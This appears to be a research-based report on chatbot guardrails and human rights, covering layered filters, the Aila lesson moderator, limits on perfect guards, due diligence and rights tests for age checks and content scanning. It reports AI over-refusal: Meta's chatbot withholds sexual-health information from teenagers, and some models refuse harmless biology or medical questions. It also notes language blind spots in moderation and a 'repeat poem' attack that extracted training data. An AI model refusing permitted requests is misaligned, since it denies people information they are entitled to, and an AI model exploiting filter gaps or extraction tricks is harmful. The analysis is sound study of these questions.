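Guardrails probably share blind spots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If the input classifier can't interpret it, the output classifier can't either, so miss rates measured in English are a poor guide to miss rates in an Indian service. Teenagers' slang could cause the same problem. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different companies may share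 training data and design choices, so buying the filter from another supplier may not make it independent.

Software engineers encountered this problem long before chatbots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a test of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Coding errors and missed signs of distress both tend to cluster on hard cases, though they are different kinds of failure.

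An extra layer is useful when it draws on information the other layers don't use. Age prediction uses patterns of activity as well as words, and a parent may notice that their child's bedroom light is on at two in the morning. Human reviewers have much better judgement than a classifier, but they can only help with the cases they are sent. If those cases come only from an automated detector, reviewers can dismiss its false alarms but can't catch the messages it misses.

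### A lesson-planning assistant with four guardrails

In September 2024, Oak National Academy, a public body that provides teaching materials to schools, released Aila, an AI assistant that teachers use to plan lessons for pupils aged 5 to 16. Aila ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had its own filters, but Oak did not think these were enough for classrooms. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes the four guardrails that Oak added.

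The first guardrail is a long set of system instructions covering good teaching, the national curriculum and what suits each age group. For a lesson on cannabis, the instructions steer Aila towards the drug's effects and the law. The second is an input check that stops malicious or manipulative requests before they reach the model.

The third is a separate AI moderator that scores each section of a lesson from 1 to 5 in a range of categories. A score below 5 in a "content guidance" category, such as upsetting language, triggers advice to the teacher. A score below 5 in a "toxic" category, such as encouraging self-harm, blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts Oak's staff. The moderator receives neither Aila's instructions nor the teacher's request, a sensible design that makes it more independent of the other layers because they cannot influence its scores.

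The fourth guardrail is the teacher, who reviews the lesson before any pupil sees it. No one reviews the homework chatbot's answers before the student sees them, so a safety record for Aila would provide little evidence about the safety of a chatbot that children use directly.

The moderator's verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. Oak deliberately made the moderator oversensitive, accepting that some harmless lessons would trigger warnings or blocks, and planned to reduce these false alarms later. That choice is easier to defend for a planning tool, where a mistaken block loses a teacher some time, than for a crisis chatbot, where it may end the only conversation a teenager was willing to have.

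Testing the moderator was harder than Oak expected. The team used Aila to produce more than 1,000 sample lessons without input from teachers, but these turned out to be the most school-appropriate versions of each topic, because teachers steer lessons in unexpected directions. Oak therefore also tested the moderator on some of the 45,000 lessons that users had created since launch.

The decision of Aila's moderator also depended on how much of a lesson it had seen. It checks a lesson as it is being written, so the title "weapons of mass destruction" could get a lesson blocked before it had any content. When the team submitted finished lessons, the same title might belong to a suitable religious studies lesson on the ethics of such weapons, and the moderator would only advise care. The team had to submit lessons in pieces to reproduce real use. Recent events, such as the 2024 US election,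 were also difficult because the underlying model's training data ended before them. Clark and colleagues do not publish the moderator's rates of missed harm or false alarms, so Aila is a better example of how to build and test layers than of how well they work.

### Why there is no perfect guardrail for every rule

Better engineering could fix many of Aila's mistakes, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that for some rules, better engineering can never fix all of them.

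A policy can be modeled as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a computer program that always returns either "block" or "pass". A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model could produce any finite piece of text, a perfect guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether it breaks the policy.

If an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy, a guard can be perfect by running it. Conversely, with a perfect guard, a computer could take any text, search for a prompt that can produce it, and run the guard on that prompt. The result would show whether the text breaks the policy, so the search and the guard together would form such an algorithm. If no such algorithm can exist, neither can a perfect guard. Any guard must then make infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could correct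 a finite number with a list of exceptions.

A guard can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases, because an algorithm can check any text for them, but no guard can perfectly enforce a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files. For example, a program might run a second program and delete the files once that one finishes. The guard would then have to determine whether the second program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

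The proof does not show how often guardrails fail in practice, because the infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that almost never occur. Suppose a finite list of replies covers more than 99.9% of what a chatbot produces. A guard could allow the permitted replies on the list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden reply through, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for any policy and pattern of use, although there is no general method for building it.

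The theorem also does not apply to a model with a fixed limit on the length of its output. Such a model can produce only a finite number of texts, so a perfect guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The theorem does not cover a rule against replies that would lead the student to self-harm, either. Amer and colleagues prove a result about harmful messages only for an imaginary reader who follows any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they say it is not a theorem about persuasion.

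They conclude that people who write rules would do better to set a tolerated error rate, for a stated use and kind of attacker, than to demand that a chatbot never produce a kind of harm defined by its meaning or effect. Perfect enforcement is still possible where the harm is a specific action that a monitor can detect and stop. For example, a program that controls a shopping assistant's payments can block every payment over $50 without interpreting the conversation that led to it.

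### Guarding a sequence of actions

Blocking one bad action may come too late if earlier steps have already made harm unavoidable. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots. A monitor estimates whether the system can still stay safe after a proposed action. If it can't, a fallback substitutes a safer action.

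The designer first defines a safety margin, which is positive when things are safe and negative after a failure. For a shopping assistant, it could be the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is the best worst-case margin still achievable:

V = max over strategies (min over time of the safety margin)

Each possible strategy has a smallest margin over time, and V is the largest of these. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

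In one of the experiments, the assistant had to bring a cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. For example, a $90 cart might contain five most expensive items that cost $44 together, the cheapest of them $8. Removing all five leaves $46, which is within budget. If the assistant starts by removing a $2 pen, it can remove only four of the expensive items, and the lowest total it can reach is $52. A filter that checks one action at a time would allow the pen's removal, but the control-theoretic guardrail would reject it because it makes success impossible.

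Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate these values from text. In simulated driving, it reached the goal safely 77.3% of the time, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training. But it often overestimated its ability to recover from a dangerous position. A conventional filter trained for the same task could only stop the car, so it had few crashes but completed no more journeys than the unguarded models. In the shopping test, the new guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o.

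Another experiment was closer to chatbot use, because the model could only advise a simulated driver. When the driver responded only to advice that seemed urgent, training raised the rate of safe arrivals from 42.9% to 53.3%. The driver still failed to arrive safely nearly half the time, even though the researchers had given the model the correct manoeuvre to recommend.

The approach suits the student's conversation in one respect. Refusing to reply to a distressed teenager can be harmful, like letting go of the steering wheel, so a good guardrail needs a safe next step. OpenAI's safety summaries move slightly in this direction by considering more than one message. But training a control-theoretic guardrail requires a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs. A car crash is easy to define and simulate, but nobody has a comparable simulator for how a lonely 15-year-old will feel after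 another month of late-night conversations.

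## How are human-rights commitments built into the design?

A company has to decide which harms its guardrails should prevent, which to tackle first and whose interests count. Many companies rely on their own principles. Human-rights law provides a list of rights that most governments have accepted, including the rights to life, privacy, information and equal treatment. The United Nations has standards for applying these rights to business.

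### Who owes what

Human-rights treaties bind states. A government must respect people's rights in its own conduct and protect them from violations by others, including companies. If a company infringes children's rights and the state has not taken reasonable steps to prevent or remedy the infringement, the UN committee that monitors the children's rights convention holds the state responsible too.

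For companies, the main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even where national law requires less. But the Principles are not a treaty, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only if a statute imposes the same requirement.

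A company's responsibilities depend on how it is connected to the harm. According to Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), a briefing on generative AI, a company must stop any of its own activities that cause or contribute to serious abuse. If a business partner causes the harm, the company should use its influence over that partner and, if this fails, end the relationship responsibly. For example, if the company behind the homework chatbot tells it to discourage students from logging off, that company causes any harm that follows. The developer of the underlying model may have had no part in the decision, but it can threaten to withdraw access.

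### Due diligence and the severity test

Companies meet this responsibility through human rights due diligence, the continuing process of identifying, preventing, tracking and accounting for a product's effects on people's rights. The homework company would begin by studying its product and talking to teenagers, parents and counsellors, then write up its findings in a human rights impact assessment. It would act on those findings, for example by switching off romantic role-play for under-18s, and track whether the change worked. It would report the results to the people affected as well as to its investors. If the chatbot had already hurt someone, the company would provide a remedy, such as an apology, compensation, deletion of data or a change to the product.

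A human-rights impact assessment is only the beginning of due diligence. The company also has to act on the assessment, keep it up to date, and start the work again whenever it replaces the underlying model.

Few companies can fix everything at once, so they rank harms by severity. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it is to repair). Suppose the chatbot gives 200,000 students the wrong date for a battle and gives three students instructions for self-harm. The wrong date has a far larger scope, but it does little damage and a correction fixes it. The self-harm instructions come first because they could lead to a death, which is the gravest outcome and irreversible. A fake nude of one classmate also ranks high, since nobody can recall the copies.

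The test is less helpful when scale, scope and irremediability rank harms differently. Mild emotional dependence among a million teenagers may or may not be worse than a serious privacy breach affecting fifty. The three criteria have no common unit, so someone has to judge which harm is more severe and should record the reasons.

### Requirements for the homework chatbot

A commitment such as "respect the right to life" is too general for an engineer to implement directly. A usable requirement needs an owner who can change the product and a test that the product could fail. The table shows one possible way to translate such commitments into requirements for the homework chatbot.

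| Right | Design requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | The chatbot never gives self-harm methods, recognises signs of crisis that build up over time, and stays supportive while pointing to human help | Developer for the trained reply; product company for detection and local help | Clinicians write long conversations, including slang and several languages, and count dangerous replies near the start and the end |
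| Privacy | Confidences disappear on a published schedule and never go into advertising or training data | Product company | An engineer plants an invented secret in a test account, waits for the deadline, then searches logs, backups and suppliers' systems for it |
| Information | Students can get accurate answers about depression, puberty or suicide in *Hamlet* | Developer and product company | Teachers and teenagers supply legitimate questions, and testers count refusals and errors |
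| Remedy | Anyone the product harms can complain and get a decision from a person with the power to fix the fault | Product company | Testers complain as a child, as a parent and as someone with no account, then record the time to a decision and whether the fault recurs |

The company should set the pass mark for each test before running it. It should also run the life and information tests on the same version of the product, since a crude filter could pass the life tests but fail the information tests. Some requirements are harder to reconcile. To recognise a crisis that builds up over weeks, the product has to keep some record of what the student said, which limits how quickly the company can delete it.

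The remedy test includes someone without an account because human rights belong to everyone a product affects, not just its customers. A student shown in a fake nude may never have used the chatbot that made it, so a complaint form that requires a login would prevent the person with the strongest complaint from filing it.

### Five kinds of company and user

Assigning an owner is hard when several firms contribute to one product. In *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), BSR, a nonprofit consultancy that advises large companies, tried to work out who can do what. It drew on published research, its own confidential assessments of generative AI products, and interviews with industry, researchers and civil society groups.

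BSR divides the value chain into data suppliers, developers of foundation models (large models that can power many products), downstream developers, deployers and individual users. Unlike the World Economic Forum's scheme, BSR's includes data suppliers, such as a firm that sells labelled text to the model's developer, and separates the company that builds the homework helper from the school that deploys it.

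One company often cannot remove a risk on its own. To stop a chatbot producing hate speech, one company may need to clean the data, another to retrain the model and a third to update the product's filter. The companies closest to users are often best placed to spot a problem, but BSR found that they may lack the money or technical skill to fix it. The foundation model's developer usually has both but cannot know every future use, so it may be impossible or inappropriate for the developer to build in comprehensive protection.

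This makes the homework company's contract with the developer part of the design. The company could ask for the developer's child-safety test results, advance notice of model changes and a named contact for urgent faults, though a small firm may not have the bargaining power to get them.

Developers have more influence over their data suppliers because they are paying customers, and BSR advises them to use that influence early. When a remedy needs work from several firms, BSR recommends that one contact point coordinate the work and keep the affected person informed. Otherwise, the firms can blame each other while the affected person waits for a remedy.

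BSR has close ties to the industry. Its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and it thanks employees of OpenAI and Google for their input. These ties give it access that outsiders lack, but also a commercial reason to be tactful. It has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments of technology products, company governance and operations, yet companies have published few AI assessments in full. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the assessments changed any products.

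### Measuring a risk to rights

Interviews can reveal how a harm might happen, but not how often. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) proposes a way to measure this for a particular use of a model. An evaluator chooses a task that could affect someone's rights, designs measurements of scale, scope and likelihood, and then judges what the results mean for each right. The method adds likelihood to the three-part severity test. The evaluator doesn't measure whether people can repair the harm, because that depends on the organisation using the model, but considers it in the final judgement.

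Likelihood combines how often the model fails at a task with how often people give it that task. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions a day about eating disorders and mishandles 2% of them, and receives 100,000 about friendships and mishandles 0.1%. It gives 20 bad replies about eating disorders and 100 about friendships. Friendship questions produce more failures despite the lower failure rate, although the eating-disorder failures may still be worse because the harm is more serious.

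Raman and colleagues tested the framework on political journalism, where newsrooms already use language models to suggest headlines. They chose articles from 14 news organisations about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Five models wrote headlines for the articles, using 12 versions of the instructions. The researchers looked at the rights of access to information and freedom of thought.

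Access to information was measured by whether a headline corrected the false claim. Of the headlines, 53.3% explicitly called it false, 28.2% cast doubt on it indirectly, and 18.5% did neither. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, failing to correct the claim in 13.8% of its headlines, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, at 24.8%.

The researchers also measured scope by checking whether the uncorrected headlines named the group under attack. Claude's did so most often, with 72.8% referring to ethnicity. Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude failed less often but that its failures had wider scope. That is true of the failures alone, but only 13.8% of Claude's headlines were uncorrected, so those that also referred to ethnicity made up about 10% of its total. Llama had 24.8% uncorrected, and at least 51.9% of those referred to ethnicity, since that was the lowest share for any model (GPT-4o's). That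 is at least 13% or so of all Llama's headlines, which makes it riskier than Claude by this count.

This measure also departs from the Guiding Principles, where scope means the number of people affected. It counts words in headlines and ignores how many people would read them. A keyword program did the full-scale sorting and matched the researchers' own labels only 78.6% of the time, so small differences between models could be errors. One example of an uncorrected headline is about the mayor of another Ohio city managing a growing Haitian population and doesn't mention pets.

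To assess the risk to freedom of thought, the researchers compared each headline's political slant with the original's. Models significantly strengthened the existing slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%, but the researchers still rated the likelihood of harm as high. A much more common change was that the models mentioned ethnicity more often than the newspapers had. Measurement can't settle whether that interferes with a reader's freedom of thought, which is a moral and legal judgement, and Raman and colleagues say that metrics alone don't establish a risk to rights.

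All five models are now out of date, so their scores are little help in choosing one today, but the method will stay useful for longer. The homework company could ask clinicians to rate how serious bad replies are, count how often they occur, and compare the results across ages and languages.

### What governments should do

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has also applied due diligence to governments. This work follows from the resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote in July 2025. OHCHR published its report, A/HRC/62/33, on 18 June 2026.

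Under a legal principle much older than AI, a state must act on dangers it knows about or ought to know about. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, traces the report's argument to cases such as the Trail Smelter arbitration, about fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, and the Corfu Channel case, about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. Researchers have already documented bias and errors in AI systems, so governments can't plausibly claim to be surprised by them.

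According to García Salamanca, OHCHR identifies four features of AI that make due diligence harder. The systems are difficult to explain, they can spread a small error rate across a whole population, they depend on large amounts of data, and their supply chains cross borders. A company might collect data in one country, pay workers to label it in another and sell the product in a third, so that no government oversees the whole process.

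CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that OHCHR wants states to require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring in real use. OHCHR also wants people to be able to contest decisions made with AI and ask for a human review. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists policing, border control, welfare and military uses as areas where states should refrain from or prohibit deployment if they can't effectively reduce the risks.

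OHCHR took a similar position in 2021, when it published *The right to privacy in the digital age*. Michelle Bachelet, then the High Commissioner, called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist, according to Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*.

A homework chatbot isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but two other parts of the 2026 report are more relevant to it. States must regulate the companies that build and sell such products, and they should attach human-rights conditions to what they buy. A public school system could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the contract includes an independent assessment, ongoing monitoring and a complaints process, and losing that sale might matter more to a small supplier than a UN recommendation.

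Enforcement is the weak point. García Salamanca notes that the report proposes no binding way to make an unwilling government comply and ends by recommending that states use OHCHR's advisory services. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it binds only the states that join it.

### Can later guardrails cure scraped training data?

So far the assumption has been that companies can make a generative AI product respect rights by adding protections. Amnesty International argues that many of the best-known products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, violate rights much earlier, when developers gather the training data. Its argument has four steps:

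1. Developers train these systems on material that software has copied in bulk from the web, a practice called web scraping. It includes personal data from people who never consented.
2. The right to privacy still covers information that people have shared publicly.
3. An interference with privacy needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. Indiscriminate mass collection is never proportionate.
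4. Systems built on such collection are therefore incompatible with the right to privacy, and states should prohibit them.

If this is right, a filter on the chatbot's replies can't undo the violation. The filter may stop the chatbot from revealing someone's address, but the developer has already taken the address without permission.

There is good evidence that scraping on this scale happens. Developers trained GPT-3, an ancestor of the models in ChatGPT, partly on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal data from its training by telling it to repeat the word "poem" over and over. Companies disclose less about newer models, so Amnesty International has to infer, reasonably, that they use similar sources.

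The claim about public information is also sound. OHCHR has written that sharing information publicly "does not render its substance unprotected". This means only that a developer needs a justification for collecting public information, and the developer may have one.

Proportionality is the weakest step. Amnesty International compares scraping for generative AI with scraping faces for facial recognition, but a facial recognition database exists to identify people. A developer training a chatbot mostly wants to capture patterns in language and has no interest in identifying anyone. Search engines also copy personal data in bulk, and many people accept this as long as they can get some results removed. A proportionality test should also weigh benefits, such as the student's free help with maths. A rule that mass collection is never proportionate ignores them.

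The legal actions that Amnesty International cites don't settle the question. Italy's privacy regulator accused OpenAI of violating data protection law, and Poland's regulator opened an investigation. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI, but that case was about copyright in musical works.

The proposed ban is narrower than it first appears because Amnesty International defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". A developer could apparently still scrape the web if it effectively removed personal data. OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that compile large amounts of personal data and trains its models not to answer requests for private information about people. Amnesty did not verify these claims and wrote that they had no direct impact on its findings. Under Amnesty's own definition, though, an effective filter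 at the point of collection would matter a great deal, and OpenAI hasn't shown that it has one. Excluding sites that compile personal data still leaves blogs and forums where people describe their illnesses or divorces.

The ban would also cover only "standalone" products such as chatbots and image generators, not AI features in larger products such as word processors. This limit is hard to reconcile with an argument about training data, because a company can use the same model in both kinds of product.

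Amnesty International points to small language models as evidence that companies have a choice about using scraped data. Many small models use narrower, specialised data, but developers can train them on scraped data too. A narrow model may also work poorly as a tutor that has to explain both quadratic equations and *Hamlet*.

A defender of the companies could accept most of these facts and still oppose a ban. Human-rights law favours the least restrictive measure that achieves a legitimate aim. Governments could instead require developers to disclose their sources, remove personal data before training and submit to audits, without taking away tools that many people use to find information. Amnesty could reply that companies have had years to take these steps voluntarily, and that the opt-outs Google and Meta offer don't remove data the companies have already scraped.

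The case for a complete ban is therefore unproven, but the point about timing is right. A privacy requirement for the homework chatbot has to cover the people whose details are in the training data as well as the student who uses it. The developer would be responsible for protecting the people in the training data. An auditor could test that protection by searching samples of the data for personal details and trying to extract them from the finished model.

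### What makes a commitment real?

A company can publish a human-rights policy without changing anything it sells. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) gives the example of a software company whose due diligence "informs its product lifecycle decisions" and whose annual reports disclose risks. This description could fit a team that can stop a dangerous release or one whose advice managers ignore.

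A clearer sign is whether the people responsible for human rights can delay a launch, and whether they have ever done so. The duty to stop harmful activities means little if the only people looking for harm have no say over the release date. Microsoft told Amnesty International that between September 2024 and April 2025, an independent firm assessed the human-rights impact of Microsoft's generative AI products across their whole lifecycle. The assessment sounds serious, but to judge its effect, an outsider would need to know which products Microsoft changed, postponed or cancelled as a result.

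Affected people also need a chance to influence the design while it can still change. Teenagers know which slang a crisis detector will miss, and victims of fake nudes can identify reporting forms that are humiliating to complete. In the headline study, two of the researchers labelled the sample themselves, and Haitian residents of Springfield might have disagreed with them about which headlines were harmful. Raman and colleagues warn that companies could use their framework for public relations, and say that it should supplement engagement with affected communities. After a consultation, a company could publish what people asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the rest.

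Complaints are harder to handle well because the company usually holds the evidence. A parent who believes that a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm may not have a copy of the conversation, and can't see the chatbot's hidden instructions or tell which version of the model replied. GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a summary of a UN expert group's presentation, describes opaque complaint systems and legal barriers and includes a call to shift the burden of proof to AI providers. García Salamanca reports that OHCHR found similar problems in 2026, including companies' use of trade secrecy to withhold information.

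In the homework example, a working complaint route would preserve the conversation as soon as the parent complained and give the family a copy, with safeguards for the child's privacy. The company would name the person responsible for the decision, set a deadline and offer an appeal to someone outside the company. If it needed answers from the model's developer, it would get them rather than send the family to find them. Its engineers would then add the failed conversation to the tests that the next version must pass.

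## When do guardrails themselves restrict people's rights?

The homework chatbot's crisis detector might save a student's life, but it works by reading messages that the student thought were private. Similarly, an age check can require an adult to upload a passport, and a filter can stop a teenager from learning how contraception works. Human-rights law has a test for when such restrictions are acceptable.

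### The four-part test

The test comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on freedoms such as speech and privacy. Its right to free expression includes seeking and receiving information, so it protects people who ask questions as well as people who publish. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains when a government may restrict that right:

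1. Legality: a published law must authorise the restriction, precisely enough for people to know what it forbids. It can't give officials unlimited discretion.
2. Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
3. Necessity: the restriction fails if the government could provide the same protection without limiting expression.
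4. Proportionality: the measure must be capable of achieving its aim, it must be the least intrusive one that would do so, and the interest it protects must be important enough to justify the cost.

The government must identify a specific threat and show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. OHCHR has applied the same requirements of necessity and proportionality to privacy. Children hold these rights too, so it isn't enough to show that a rule is meant to benefit them.

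Because the treaty binds states, a government must justify a law that requires chatbots to check identity documents. A company that voluntarily introduces the same check doesn't violate the treaty, though it may fall short of the UN Guiding Principles. The government's duty to protect people from private conduct covers free expression only to the extent that the right can apply between private parties, and that extent is very much open to debate.

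Companies can apply the test by assessing each guardrail as well as the product. The Global Network Initiative's *Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights’ Inquiry* praises the UK's Online Safety Act for requiring a human rights impact assessment of every proposed mitigation. The Initiative's members include technology companies and civil society groups.

The table applies the test to four disputed guardrails.

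| Guardrail | Right protected | Right restricted | Less intrusive alternative | Fact that would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks that collect adults' identity data | Children's safety | Adults' privacy and anonymous access to information | A check that reveals only whether someone is over 18 | How many more children identity checks protect than estimates based on behaviour |
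| Scanning private conversations for signs of self-harm | Life | Privacy | Automatic on-screen help, with human review only for acute danger | How often alerts bring useful help, and how many teenagers stop confiding |
| Refusing teenagers' sexual-health questions | Children's health and protection from sexual content | Access to information, and health itself | Answers from sources that clinicians have checked | Whether teenagers who meet a refusal find accurate answers elsewhere |
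| Excluding minors from a product | Children's safety and development | Information, expression and education | A restricted version for teenagers | Whether excluded teenagers come to less harm than those using the restricted version |

### Age checks and adults' privacy

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager has to submit a selfie or identity document to get the adult settings back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some of these adults saw the check as an invasion of privacy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that asking for ID is "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID*.

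The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, disagrees. EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating* argues that every method of checking age links people's offline identity to their online activity, and that the resulting data can leak, as it already has from several verification providers. This argument is convincing for passport scans but weaker for estimating age from how someone uses ChatGPT, because that requires no new document.

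But guessing people's ages can also intrude on their privacy. Privacy International warns in its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) that AI can infer highly sensitive facts from ordinary data. OpenAI bases its age predictions partly on the general topics a person talks about. It stops making them once the person verifies their age, so an adult who objects to the predictions may have to submit a selfie or an ID to stop them.

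The verification step could also collect less data. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate from the verification firm, but not the ID or selfie. For an adult, confirmation that they are over 18 should be enough.

### Scanning for signs of self-harm

A false alarm can lead an OpenAI reviewer to read a teenager's private conversation needlessly. OpenAI doesn't give parents access to the conversations themselves, which limits the intrusion.

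A guardrail that doesn't work can't be proportionate, even if its aim is good. The missing parental alerts that Chatterjee reported are therefore a privacy problem as well as a safety problem, because if those results are typical, teenagers are giving up privacy for little protection.

Detecting harmful messages more accurately may require more intrusion into private conversations. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but innocent if an older sibling is planning a surprise present. Software can't tell the two apart without knowing who sent the message and what else they said. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that reading whole conversations exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis.

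Who receives the alert also matters. The 15-year-old in the homework example has been writing about arguments at home, and a message to a parent could make those arguments worse. OpenAI already lets adults nominate a friend or relative. Letting teenagers nominate someone too, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would be less intrusive and might make them more willing to ask for help.

### Refusing questions about sexual health

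Parmar (2026) reported in *Leaked documents show Meta cracking down on access to abortion information* that Meta's internal rules stop its chatbot from discussing abortion with minors. KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* reports that the rules also forbid "advice or opinion about sexual health", and that a Meta spokesperson disputed the claims. Briefly's *Zuck's Chatbot Might Flirt With Minors* lists contraception, preventing sexually transmitted infections, menstrual health and consent among the restricted subjects.

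If the reports are accurate, a government that imposed the same rules would struggle to pass the test. Teenagers couldn't have known what the chatbot was withholding, because the rules became public only through a leak. Refusing to explain how to avoid an infection probably works against any aim of protecting health. The UN Human Rights Committee requires limits meant to protect morals to be based on principles that don't come exclusively from a single tradition.

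There are reasons to restrict some answers. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, welcomed the rules as protection for minors, and many parents would rather discuss sex with their children themselves. Chatbots also make mistakes. In *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot*, a study of teenagers' views on a purpose-built chatbot called Roo, one participant said of general chatbots, "It does literally just lie sometimes." Another suggested training a model specifically on trusted sources, which would deal with the errors while still giving teenagers an answer.

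### How often do chatbots refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate and harmless requests, is sometimes deliberate. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that OpenAI's stricter limits on teenagers' firearms questions apply even when a question "appears harmless". More often, over-refusal is a mistake, and its measured rate depends heavily on which questions researchers choose.

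*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts from published over-refusal tests. The models had little room left to improve on the classic tests. Developers may have learned to handle these familiar prompts without solving the general problem of models refusing harmless requests.

Models also refused few medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), which collected 400 answers from each of four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, which together accounted for about 14 of its 16 refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two questions in 3,600. The count excludes vague or incomplete answers, which can be just as unhelpful to a patient.

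Alarming words make models much more likely to refuse safe prompts. *TukaBench* (2026) tested safe prompts containing words that sound dangerous, in English and six African languages, and models often refused close to half of them. In the African languages, the models also gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies. A student who asks a harmless question in one of those languages may get a useless reply and have no refusal to complain about.

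Developers also differ in how often their models refuse legitimate requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless biology research prompts, and three other Anthropic models refused about a third. The median for US models from other companies was 1.7%. Anthropic may have accepted more refusals to reduce the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, but the low median shows that refusing most legitimate questions is avoidable. Whether the extra refusals are proportionate depends on how much dangerous help they prevent.

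*PowerBench* (2026) reviews earlier tests and notes that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones, which suggests a general trade-off. A company that publishes only the share of harmful requests its chatbot refuses therefore leaves out how often the chatbot refuses safe ones.

### Who bears the errors?

A lawful restriction can't discriminate, so a low average error rate isn't enough. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. Others resembled hate speech but were harmless, such as those that quoted abuse to condemn it. The results below are for the larger of two Qwen3Guard models, which screen messages to chatbots.

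| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The larger Qwen3Guard model could barely separate hateful from harmless sentences in Hindi, even though Hindi had the lowest rate of false flags of all eleven languages. A low rate of false flags therefore doesn't show that a guardrail serves a language's speakers well. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.54 in Hindi, the same as the smaller Qwen3Guard. In nine other languages, the average rose from 0.65 for the smaller model to 0.81 for the larger one, so the more capable model widened the gap between Hindi and those languages.

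These rates overstate the errors in ordinary conversation because the sentences were deliberately difficult. The test also used the Qwen3Guard models outside their intended task. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety software. Chance can also produce gaps between languages. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and testers used 100 sentences per language, the best and worst results would differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. The gaps in missed hate for Arabic and Hindi are much too large for chance to explain.

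Chatbots can fail in the same way. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali.

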